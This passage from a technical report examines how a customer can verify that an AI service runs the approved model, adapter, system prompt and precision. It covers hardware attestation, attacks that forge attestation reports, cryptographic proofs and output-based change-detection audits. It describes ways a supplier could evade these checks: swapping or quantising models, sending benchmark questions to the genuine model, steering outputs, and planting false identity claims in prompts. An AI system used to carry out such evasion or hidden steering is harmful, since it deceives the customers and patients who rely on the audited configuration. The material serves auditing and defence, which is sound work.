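A hospital that expected 49 would notice if the entries were reordered, the runtime was missing or the adapter was different. In the toy version, the supplier could hide a different adapter by adding a fourth entry of 240, which takes the register from 26 back to 49. With SHA-384, nobody can feasibly find such an entry. Software can therefore add to the register but cannot remove an entry without restarting the virtual machine.

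The supplier's hash-chained log used much the same formula, and the supplier could rewrite that log by recomputing every later digest. The supplier can't rewrite the register this way because the hardware holds the latest value. But the register reflects only the events that are entered into it. If the runtime loads the other adapter after startup without entering its digest, the value remains 49.

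To read the register, the hospital's software sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. On TDX, the processor returns a report with the measurements and the challenge, along with a code that exposes tampering. A separate Intel component then checks the code and signs the report (*PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026). A report recorded earlier would contain the wrong challenge.

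The client then has to check the report. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains how a program on the customer's side does this for the company's protected models on AMD hardware:

1. It checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers.
2. It compares the measurements with approved values.
3. It confirms that the report answers its own challenge.
4. It confirms that the report covers the key it will use to encrypt requests.

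If any check fails, the program sends nothing. The key matters because a report alone shows only that an approved machine exists somewhere. On Intel hardware, Cohere's program instead accepts a token from an Intel service, and the token is valid for a few minutes. Cohere's app also displays the attestation results, but Cohere warns customers not to rely on this display because nothing ties it to their connection.

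The hospital also needs a source for the approved values. Cohere publishes signed lists of them for its AMD deployments. If the hospital instead recorded the values on the day of its tests, a later match would indicate that the measured parts had stayed the same, even if the hospital did not know exactly what software they contained.

### What the registers and GPU reports cover

TDX has one register for the virtual machine's initial contents and four that software can extend while the machine runs, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists what each register covers on its service.

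| TDX register | What it covers on Google Cloud |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration |
| RTMR1 | Boot loader |
| RTMR2 | Kernel and the command line that starts it |
| RTMR3 | Whatever the operator's software chooses to enter |

None of these registers covers a model automatically. The operator can put a digest of the weights on the kernel's command line, which RTMR2 covers, or have its software record the digest in RTMR3. Cohere gives the inference software and its configuration as examples of what RTMR3 can hold. The hospital would need to know how its own supplier used RTMR3.

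AMD's hardware has only one such register, which it fills at launch. On Google Cloud, that register covers the virtual firmware and the initial state of the virtual processors, but not the kernel. A virtual security chip records the later boot stages, and software rather than hardware attests to those records. On Microsoft Azure, Cohere ties the virtual chip to the hardware by having the hardware report cover both the firmware that runs the chip and the chip's keys.

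Nvidia's GPUs produce separate reports. According to Cohere, these include the GPU model, a comparison of its firmware with reference values, the driver version, and whether secure boot and debug mode are on. Cohere does not list a digest of the weights, adapter or prompt in the GPU's memory. The hospital can use a good GPU report to confirm that the supplier is using a genuine GPU with approved firmware, but it has to learn from the virtual machine what that GPU is running.

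### Checking every read from disk

A startup measurement can miss a model's weights because the runtime usually reads them after the machine has started. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in protected hardware, describes a solution called Modelwrap, which measures a rule about the weights in advance and has the kernel enforce it later.

Modelwrap puts the model's files in a read-only disk image, splits the image into 4-kilobyte blocks, and computes a 32-byte digest of each block. It then groups these digests, hashes each group, and repeats this until one digest remains, which is the root of the resulting Merkle tree. Any change to the image changes the root.

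Each group contains 128 digests, which fill one 4-kilobyte block. The hospital's 4-bit model, at about 4.5 gigabytes, would have about 1.1 million blocks, with three levels of groups above them. The kernel could check any one block with four hash computations instead of rehashing the whole model. The digests add about 32 bytes of storage for every 4,096 bytes of model, or 0.8%, which matches Tinfoil's measurements.

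Tinfoil puts the root on the kernel's command line, so the startup measurement covers it. When the runtime reads a block of weights, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity checks the block against the root. If they don't match, the runtime gets an error instead of the data. The runtime needs no modification, and nobody can replace a file after it is checked and before it is used. The loader in the earlier Intel TDX adapter experiment also prevented such replacement, by keeping the checked bytes in memory.

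In Tinfoil's worst-case test, dm-verity's checks made loading the weights from a fast disk about 80% slower. The checks do not slow down replies because, as Tinfoil explains, dm-verity is no longer involved once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

This also limits what Modelwrap can establish. It prevents the runtime from reading altered weights from that disk, but SGLang and vLLM can both replace the weights in memory with others that arrive over the network, and Modelwrap cannot stop this. The tree does not cover an adapter from another source, or the system prompt and temperature in a request. If the runtime quantises the weights as it loads them, the tree covers only the original 16-bit files.

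The software in the virtual machine determines whether the supplier can replace weights or load adapters after startup. The supplier could build an image without commands for these changes, and the startup measurement would cover that image. To make such a change, it would then have to restart with a new image, and the next report would differ. Tinfoil's claim to prove "exactly what model is running" therefore depends on the restrictions in the measured software. Someone the hospital trusts would have to read that software, because its digest does not show which commands it accepts.

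### Does every change alter the report?

Not every change to a deployment's configuration would show up in its attestation report. Suppose the booking assistant ran on TDX with an Nvidia GPU and a Modelwrap disk.

| Change | Would a new report be different? |
|---|---|
| Another checkpoint on the disk | Yes if the supplier also changes the root; otherwise the weights fail to load |
| Different GPU firmware | Yes, in the GPU's report |
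| Quantisation at load time | Only if a register covers the launch settings |
| Another adapter during service | Only if the measured software enters it in a register |
| New weights sent to memory | Only if the measured software enters them in a register |
| New system prompt or temperature in a request | No |
| New program behind the calendar tool | No |

Without extra measurements, the assumption fails for five of the seven changes. For adapters and weights, the supplier could block the changes instead.

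Even a register that covers a component may not identify it exactly. One register on Google Cloud's virtual security chip records which signing keys the startup process accepts, so two different system images signed with the same key produce the same value. Another register leaves out most of the firmware file so that routine firmware updates don't break customers' checks. These are reasonable choices, since users would soon ignore a check that failed after every update. Other registers on the same chip cover the kernel and its commands, so the hospital would need to compare several.

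A report also describes the system at the moment the hardware made the report. If the supplier changes the adapter at 12:05, a report from noon will not show the change. A new report reflects a configuration change only if it covers the changed component, and a report from startup remains reliable only if the system measures or blocks later changes.

### Attesting one conversation

Chantasantitam and colleagues, whose paper dates from January 2026, measure the operation that produces a result. They built their system on Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. When a chat model replies, the system attests that

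reply = model(tokenizer(earlier messages and replies, new message))

The signed evidence contains the GPU's report and digests of the model, tokenizer, history, new message and reply. It reflects the effective configuration more closely than a startup measurement does, because it applies to a particular reply.

For quantisation, the evidence contains digests of the original model, the tokenizer, the settings, the chosen method and the resulting model. Liu and Tsai often could not rebuild a published 4-bit file from its source, even when they had no reason to suspect tampering. A hospital could use this evidence to link the two files without repeating the conversion.

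Fine-tuning evidence can also cover the starting adapter and the training data. The data may be too large for protected memory, and training usually reads it in random order, so an ordinary register would have a different value after every run. The system instead hashes each record together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. The product is the same in any order, and including the positions prevents an attacker from secretly replacing one record with another.

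For Llama 3.1 8B, the overhead depends on the operation. Percentages here are relative to the time the same operation takes on TDX without the extra measurements.

| Operation | Without measurement | With measurement | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data in memory | 268.30 minutes | 268.81 minutes | 0.2% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits with AWQ | 773.84 seconds | 812.92 seconds | 5.1% |
| One prompt | 14.54 seconds | 43.31 seconds | 198% |
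| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227.02 seconds | 256.19 seconds | 12.8% |

Hashing the 15-gigabyte model accounts for most of the time added to a prompt, and takes about 27 seconds regardless of the conversation's length. A booking assistant could not make every patient wait that long, but it could attest a whole session instead of each prompt.

The paper's abstract reports an overhead below 11% for common operations, but the paper's results show 11.39% for the Llama chat session. That percentage is the extra time divided by the total time, rather than by the time without measurement. The two smaller models had lower overheads of 3.8% and 6.7%, calculated the same way. None of these figures includes the overhead of TDX itself.

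The chat evidence has no separate entries for an adapter or the sampling temperature, so a verifier would have to establish how the measured software handles them. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used a program called Tamarin to check their protocol for logical flaws and found that it met its security goals. That analysis assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as promised and excludes physical attacks.

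### Repeated checks during use

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps checking a model while it runs on a phone or similar device. The system protects the device's maker against resellers who might install another model.

The maker slightly adjusts the weights so that secret test inputs produce a hidden signature, or watermark, in the outputs of each layer. After every 100 tokens of text, software in the protected area picks a few layers at random, copies them and checks their watermarks. If a model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them and each round checks k, the chance of escaping detection in r rounds is

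P = (C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the system checks four per round. An attacker who altered four layers would escape one round 61% of the time, but ten rounds, or 1,000 tokens, only 0.7% of the time. With one altered layer, the chance of escaping ten rounds would be 31%. Random checks are thus much better at finding large replacements in long conversations than small ones in short replies.

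The watermark checks only sample the model, so a supervising program called a hypervisor monitors the memory pages that hold it between rounds. The hypervisor is meant to stop the model if anyone modifies those pages, for example to add an adapter. Zhang and colleagues tested the watermark on altered layers, but they support the page monitoring with an argument about the design instead of an experiment.

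On average, the checks increased the time per token by 8.3% for 8-bit models and 9.3% for 4-bit models. Running the entire model inside the protected area increased it by 626% and 473%, respectively.

The system relies on the operating system to be trustworthy and to report changes to the memory pages correctly. A phone maker can reasonably trust software it installed and locked, but the hospital cannot trust its supplier's server in the same way. A similar design for the hospital would need hardware to protect the operating system as well.

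### A draft format for AI agents

A verifier can compare deployments more easily if their reports use the same fields. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a general format for attestation evidence, the Entity Attestation Token. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes additional fields, called claims, for AI agents.

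The claims include a model identifier, digests of the model file and its structure, an identifier for the training data and a digest of the rules on acceptable inputs. Other claims list the agent's owner, its capabilities, the addresses it may contact and its software dependencies. An agent that uses several models can have a separate set of claims for each, and different companies can sign their own parts.

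The proposal has no specific claims for adapters, system prompts, tool descriptions or sampling settings, although it mentions prompts and tools as possible future additions. It also recommends hashing the model's file instead of the weights in memory. A file hash is easier to compare with a public catalogue, but it would not reveal quantisation at load time or an adapter merged in memory.

Messous and colleagues recommend connecting the claims to hardware "where available". Without that connection, the token would be the operator's signed declaration in a standard format, and it could be false.

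The proposal is an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted, not an IETF standard. Version 01 is dated 23 February 2026 and was set to expire on 27 August 2026. A related draft on agents' abilities, the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, has also expired.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

All these systems depend on hardware that keeps its signing keys secret and its protected memory intact. Researchers broke one or both of these protections several times in 2025 and 2026.

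In the TEE.fail attack of October 2025, researchers attached a device between the processor and its memory and extracted signing keys from Intel machines that passed every check that they were up to date. The researchers could then run GPU work outside the protected area while still passing Nvidia's attestation. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside what it promises to prevent. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix.

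DDRop, from September 2026, also requires physical access, but only briefly, and the device costs less than $200. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) could forge attestation reports on TDX by making the machine keep old data, because the processor can detect whether its memory is encrypted but not whether it is current. The effect on AMD's hardware was more limited. Intel and AMD both placed the attack outside their threat models, and no simple software patch can fix it, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

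Other attacks need only software. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and forge SEV-SNP's reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. AMD acknowledged the flaw and listed firmware updates. A later attack, Mior, has similar effects (XCA, *Mior*, 2026). To use it, an attacker must control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the server's basic startup software (Khandelwal, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*). Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, lets an attacker read protected data.

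| Attack | What the attacker must control | Can the attacker produce false attestation evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | The physical machine | Yes, with stolen Intel keys |
| Fabricked | The host's software | Yes, on AMD |
| DDRop | The host's software and, briefly, the physical machine | Yes, on Intel TDX |
| Mior | The hypervisor and BIOS | Yes, on AMD |

An attacker may not need to forge a report. In July 2026, researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar showed that a client could verify a genuine server and then encrypt its data for another machine without detecting the switch. They tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

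Attestation is still useful to the hospital despite these attacks. A supplier that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company normally has no access to the memory slots or BIOS, so it could not carry out the attacks in the table without the cloud company's help. A supplier that owns the server has the access it needs, so the hospital should find out who controls the physical machine. It cannot learn this from an ordinary software measurement.

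### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can also provide evidence about a reply without trusted hardware. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can convince the hospital that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the model's weights. The hospital could instead recompute the reply if it had the weights, but the supplier may want to keep them private.

The supplier first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each reply, it then proves that weights matching this commitment, applied to the given input by the specified rules, produce the given output. If the supplier used other weights and got a different output, it could not feasibly create a valid proof of that output.

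The hospital can check such a proof with much less work than running the model. A simple test for matrix multiplication shows why. Suppose the supplier claims that Y = WX, where all three matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. Computing WX in the ordinary way takes 4,096³, or about 69 billion, multiplications. The hospital could instead choose a random vector v and check whether

W(Xv) = Yv

This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 50 million multiplications of individual numbers. If Y is wrong and the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a large prime p, the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p. This version still requires the hospital to know W. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random tests with commitments so the weights can stay secret.

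These systems compute with whole numbers, so the supplier first has to convert the model, which is a form of quantisation. *Sable* measured small losses at 8 bits, which suggests that the conversion need not reduce accuracy much. But the proof would apply to the converted model, so the hospital should test that version.

Even with a valid proof, the hospital must also know that the commitment belongs to the model it approved. If the proof keeps the prompt secret, the hospital learns only that some prompt led to the reply. To verify the system prompt, it needs either the resolved prompt or proof that that prompt contains the approved instructions. If the model samples its tokens, the statement being proved must include the temperature and random numbers. The proof does not cover a filter that rewrites the reply afterwards unless the supplier includes that step.

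The main obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the computation they require. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove the answer to one prompt. Newer methods may be faster, but Chantasantitam and colleagues still considered the computation a barrier to practical use in 2026. They cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network far smaller than a modern language model. Producing their own hardware-based evidence added 29 seconds to one Llama prompt, though the comparison with zkLLM is rough because the models and machines were different.

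The hospital could reduce the computing needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of replies, after patients had received them. The supplier would not know in advance which replies the hospital would choose, so it would have to save the data needed to prove any of them. At 803 seconds per proof, the supplier would need 67 hours of computing to prove 300 replies, the sample size in the earlier example of resolved prompts.

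## Detecting changes from a model's outputs

Attestation and cryptographic proofs both require the supplier's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the hospital can still send the assistant test messages and look for signs of a change in the replies. What the hospital can learn depends on what it can compare those replies with.

| Question | What the tester compares the outputs with |
|---|---|
| Which model is this? | Outputs from each model on a list of candidates |
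| Does it match a reference? | Outputs from a trusted copy of the approved system |
| Has it changed since last week? | Last week's outputs from the same service |

These questions can have different answers. If the supplier switched to a smaller model before the hospital collected its first replies, a weekly comparison would show no change, but a comparison with a trusted copy would probably reveal the switch. A quantised copy of the right model would pass an identity test but might fail a comparison with the original.

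Unrelated models are fairly easy to tell apart. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites text classifiers that distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. The hospital has the harder task of detecting a configuration change when the model itself is the right one.

### Comparing two sets of replies

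*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the other two questions as one statistical problem. A tester collects replies from a reference and from the service, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. To look for changes over time, the tester uses the service's earlier replies as the reference.

Their preferred test lines up two replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where the tokens match. It then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

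distance = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the service's set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose every reply is one word. The reference answers "Tuesday" 70% of the time and "Wednesday" 30%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the reference match 58% of the time, two from the service match 50% of the time, and a reply from the reference matches one from the service 50% of the time. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. If the service also answered 70/30, the distance would be zero.

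For longer replies, the test adds up the matches at every position. This works well with few samples, but it compares only how often each token appears at each position, so two systems that combine the same tokens in different ways could have a distance of zero.

Two samples from the same system also differ a little by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore draw many pairs of samples from the reference and measure the distance within each pair. They raise an alarm only if the distance between the service's sample and the reference is larger than 95% of these distances.

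They tested this on five Llama and Mistral models by having them continue 25 Wikipedia passages. With an average of ten replies per passage, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across quantised and watermarked versions. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the models were trained on computer code and tested on the Wikipedia passages.

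In summer 2024, the researchers audited 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, including every endpoint they tested from Perplexity. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

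Together AI passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of the company and say they shared nothing with any audited provider before publication.

### Where tests of text fail

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could escape such tests. They first trained classifiers to distinguish the outputs of four models from those of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 training texts per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, which is no better than guessing.

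They also found that Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit weights in smaller models less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues had reported good detection of 8-bit weights with similar prompts, so how well the test detects them remains in dispute. The test worked better on larger models, but when 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit model and the rest from the original, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate.

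Benchmarks were little better at detecting changes. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. A provider can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. A provider that doesn't disclose the temperature can blame a low score on that setting.

Exact comparison, by contrast, produces false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests for two models to commercial services and ran the same requests on their own machines, always picking the highest-scoring token. None of the outputs matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed, so this test would flag every provider.

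### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return log probabilities along with the reply's text. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use them to detect changes to a model with the one-letter prompt "x" and a one-token reply. The prompt does not have to relate to the change, because most changes to a model alter many of its weights and so shift the log probabilities slightly for any prompt. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better.

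Because the numbers also vary between identical requests, the method compares averages:

1. Send "x" several times in each of two periods and record the log probabilities.
2. If a token is missing from one response, assign it the lowest log probability in that response.
3. Average each token's log probability over each period.
4. Compute the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

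If n tokens appear in total, and token i has averages aᵢ and bᵢ in the two periods, the result is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here is an invented example with two tokens and three responses in each period.

| Token | Last week | Average | Today | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.61, −0.62 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.20 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.06 | −1.05 | 0.15 |

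S is the mean of 0.10 and 0.15, or 0.125. The tester uses a permutation test to check whether chance could explain this value. They pool the six responses, split them into two groups of three in other ways, and compute S for each split. If nothing changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, and S for the real split should be similar to S for the others. The p-value is the share of splits with an S of at least 0.125.

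Three responses per period are too few for the result to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Six responses can be split into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways. The real split always counts towards the p-value, and so does its mirror image, with the two groups swapped, because S ignores the direction of a difference. The p-value of a full test therefore cannot be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. The result in the example would not pass, even though every number has moved well outside its old range. With four responses per period, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten, as Chauvin and colleagues used in their experiments, it is about 0.00001.

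They tested the method on 290 variants, made by altering each of five models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) in 58 ways. The alterations were ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, removal of weights and random noise, ranging from tiny to drastic. The table reports AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1.

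| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The error ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the large difference in cost is better established than the small difference in accuracy. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten new responses takes ten hours. The method was especially sensitive to removed weights. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of them, while the algebra questions required the removal of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required the removal of half.

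All three methods were worse at detecting adapter changes. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. The supplier probably trained the booking adapter for more than 256 steps, so replacing it might be easier to detect, but the experiment does not establish this.

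None of the 290 variants was a quantised model or had a different system prompt, although Chauvin and colleagues name both among the changes they want to detect. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, so the method may well detect it, but the AUC of 0.915 is not evidence that it does. A new system prompt would probably shift the numbers too. But if the assistant's prompt contained the date, the numbers might also shift each day, so the hospital would have to keep the date fixed in its tests.

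### Monitoring 189 endpoints

The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. At a significance threshold of 0.05, the 8,760 hourly tests in a year would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint. They therefore reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

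They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the weights to stay the same. No provider confirmed a change. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

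None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints had a suspected change. One of them was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later counted 129 system fingerprints. The two studies covered different months, but their results are consistent with the explanation that fingerprints can change while the model does not. The strict threshold may also have hidden small changes. And because the method compares adjacent days, it could miss a gradual change that a comparison with the day of approval would reveal.

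Most services do not support this method. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, only 164, or 23%, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive. The hospital's booking page shows only text, so the hospital would have to ask the supplier for the log probabilities.

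### Services that return only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that achieves nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied for the highest score.

A low temperature magnifies small changes to such a tie. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one of them by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, a change that would take thousands of samples to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%. For an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a wide margin, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature.

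To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then samples each of these prompts 50 times as a reference. Later checks use five of the prompts, with three new samples each. Each check needs several prompts because three samples from an unchanged 50/50 tie are all the same a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, all five would give three identical samples by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

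On altered versions of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. These tests covered the same kinds of alterations as the log probability study, so they also left out quantisation and prompt changes.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 73 to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included reasoning models. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who missed the notice could have learned of the change from the test.

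*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service run by Project VAIL that uses the same prompts for every model. The service sends 800 short requests, converts the replies into vectors, and compares their distribution with that of an earlier set. It accumulates evidence over successive comparisons, so a small but lasting difference eventually triggers an alarm.

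The researchers tested the system on five kinds of change to a model they hosted themselves. It detected a new model family, a new version, a different inference engine and 8-bit quantisation at the next hourly check. A temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The researchers give no error rates, so the results show that the system can detect these changes but not how reliably. The results also suggest that Cai and colleagues' classifiers failed on 8-bit models because the difference was too small to recognise in one text, though it can be detected across hundreds.

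None of these experiments tested whether a service was still using a given system prompt. The hospital could adapt Gao and colleagues' test by running a trusted copy of the model with the approved prompt and comparing its replies with the assistant's. It would have to send messages whose replies depend on the prompt, such as medical questions, because two prompts may lead to nearly the same reply to a greeting. The published evidence on prompt changes comes from methods that repeat the model's computations.

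### Recomputing a reply

An auditor who has the approved weights can run a request again and compare the results. This takes less computing than generating the original reply, because the auditor has the finished text and can process all its tokens together instead of one at a time. The comparison needs a tolerance, because identical requests can give slightly different numbers.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations. For every 32 new tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes. The auditor recomputes the values and counts how many differ in position or rough size. The check fails if there are more than 38 mismatches or if the finer digits differ by a large amount.

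| What the provider ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The approved setup on other processors or attention software | At most 28 |
| Added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests. This is the most relevant evidence on system prompts for the hospital, because the auditor supplies the approved prompt and any hidden addition changes the activations. But the test covered only three additions, all meant to change the answers. Ong and colleagues expect small prompt edits and slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

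The paper's claim of 100% accuracy in detecting precision also applies only to telling 16-bit from 32-bit computation. The margin between 8 and 16 bits was small, and Ong and colleagues think reliable detection might require the same hardware and attention software on both sides.

Activations also do not show how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write a reply with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the approved one, and submit the correct activations. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) addresses this by also checking the random choices. Most inference engines draw a token by adding random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each candidate token's score and picking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the noise and predict nearly every token.

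In the earlier booking example, "Tuesday" had a score of 3, "Wednesday" 2 and "Friday" 0. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed adds 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. The totals are 3.2, 3.1 and −0.3, so the auditor expects "Tuesday". If the service returned "Wednesday", its total is only 0.1 below that of "Tuesday", which rounding could explain. The gap for "Friday" would be 3.5, which is too large to be caused by rounding. The method, Token-DiFR, averages these gaps over many tokens, with a cap so that a few extreme values do not dominate. It flags the service if the average is larger than in trusted runs.

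Karvonen and colleagues also built a version for activations. The table shows roughly how many tokens each version needed to distinguish the altered Llama 3.1 8B from the approved one almost perfectly.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| 8-bit key-value cache | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | Cannot detect it |
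| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand | Cannot detect it |

Token-DiFR needs more text because a slightly altered model often picks the same tokens, sometimes more than 95% of the time. When the trusted runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B included different processors, Token-DiFR missed the small temperature change and a simulated bug that replaced one token in 100 with a random choice between the top two. It detected both when the hardware and software matched.

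The tolerance is partly a choice. For the Qwen model, ordinary runs with Hugging Face's software differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues left those runs out of their main baseline. If they had counted them as acceptable, an 8-bit cache would have been harder to detect.

Token-DiFR should also detect the steering that Camargo describes. If the supplier secretly added 1.5 to the private clinic's score, the auditor would find unexplained gaps of up to 1.5 wherever this changed the choice. The hospital would need to set the seed itself, because a supplier that chose the seed could try several until one gave the reply it wanted. Temperature 0 requires no seed, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can already check a service that accepts this setting.

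An auditor can check a random sample of replies, as with cryptographic proofs. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. The developers used TOPLOC to verify that those computers had generated text correctly. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generation, and the developers did not reveal in advance which batches they would check.

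To recompute the booking assistant's replies, the auditor would need the 4-bit checkpoint, the adapter, the sampling settings and the complete resolved prompt, including the patient's messages. A supplier might refuse to share its adapter. Cryptographic proofs avoid this problem but require far more computing. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), checking a proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights, but producing the result and its proof took about 13.9 hours.

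### Asking the model about its precision

The simplest test would be to ask the assistant whether it is quantised. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) reports this test on four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, each at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The questions covered anomalies, quantisation and the number of bits per weight, and were asked in 240 versions with the answer options in different orders.

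The models' answers about whether they were quantised were uninformative. They were about the same at 8 bits as at 16. At 4 bits, some models, such as Qwen3-8B, answered more often that they were quantised, while others hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantisation methods. Showing a model some of its own text did not make its answers more informative.

The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could identify a model's precision. Using the generated text, it was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Using the model's internal states just after the first quantised layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time. This fits the DiFR results, in which detecting 4-bit weights took a few tokens from activations but hundreds from text.

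Izawa and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the precision from these internal states. The adapter was always right when the model had been quantised with the method used in training, GPTQ with groups of 128 weights. It reported 16 bits for 8-bit models quantised with AWQ or plain rounding, and even a different GPTQ group size sharply reduced its accuracy. The adapter had learned to recognise particular rounding patterns, so it is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know which method a supplier has switched to.

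A model's answers to questions about its identity are also easy to manipulate. Cai and colleagues told three models in the system prompt that they were Llama, made by Meta, and the models often repeated the claim. A supplier could add "you run at 16 bits" to the booking assistant's prompt in the same way.

### Finding the cause of a difference

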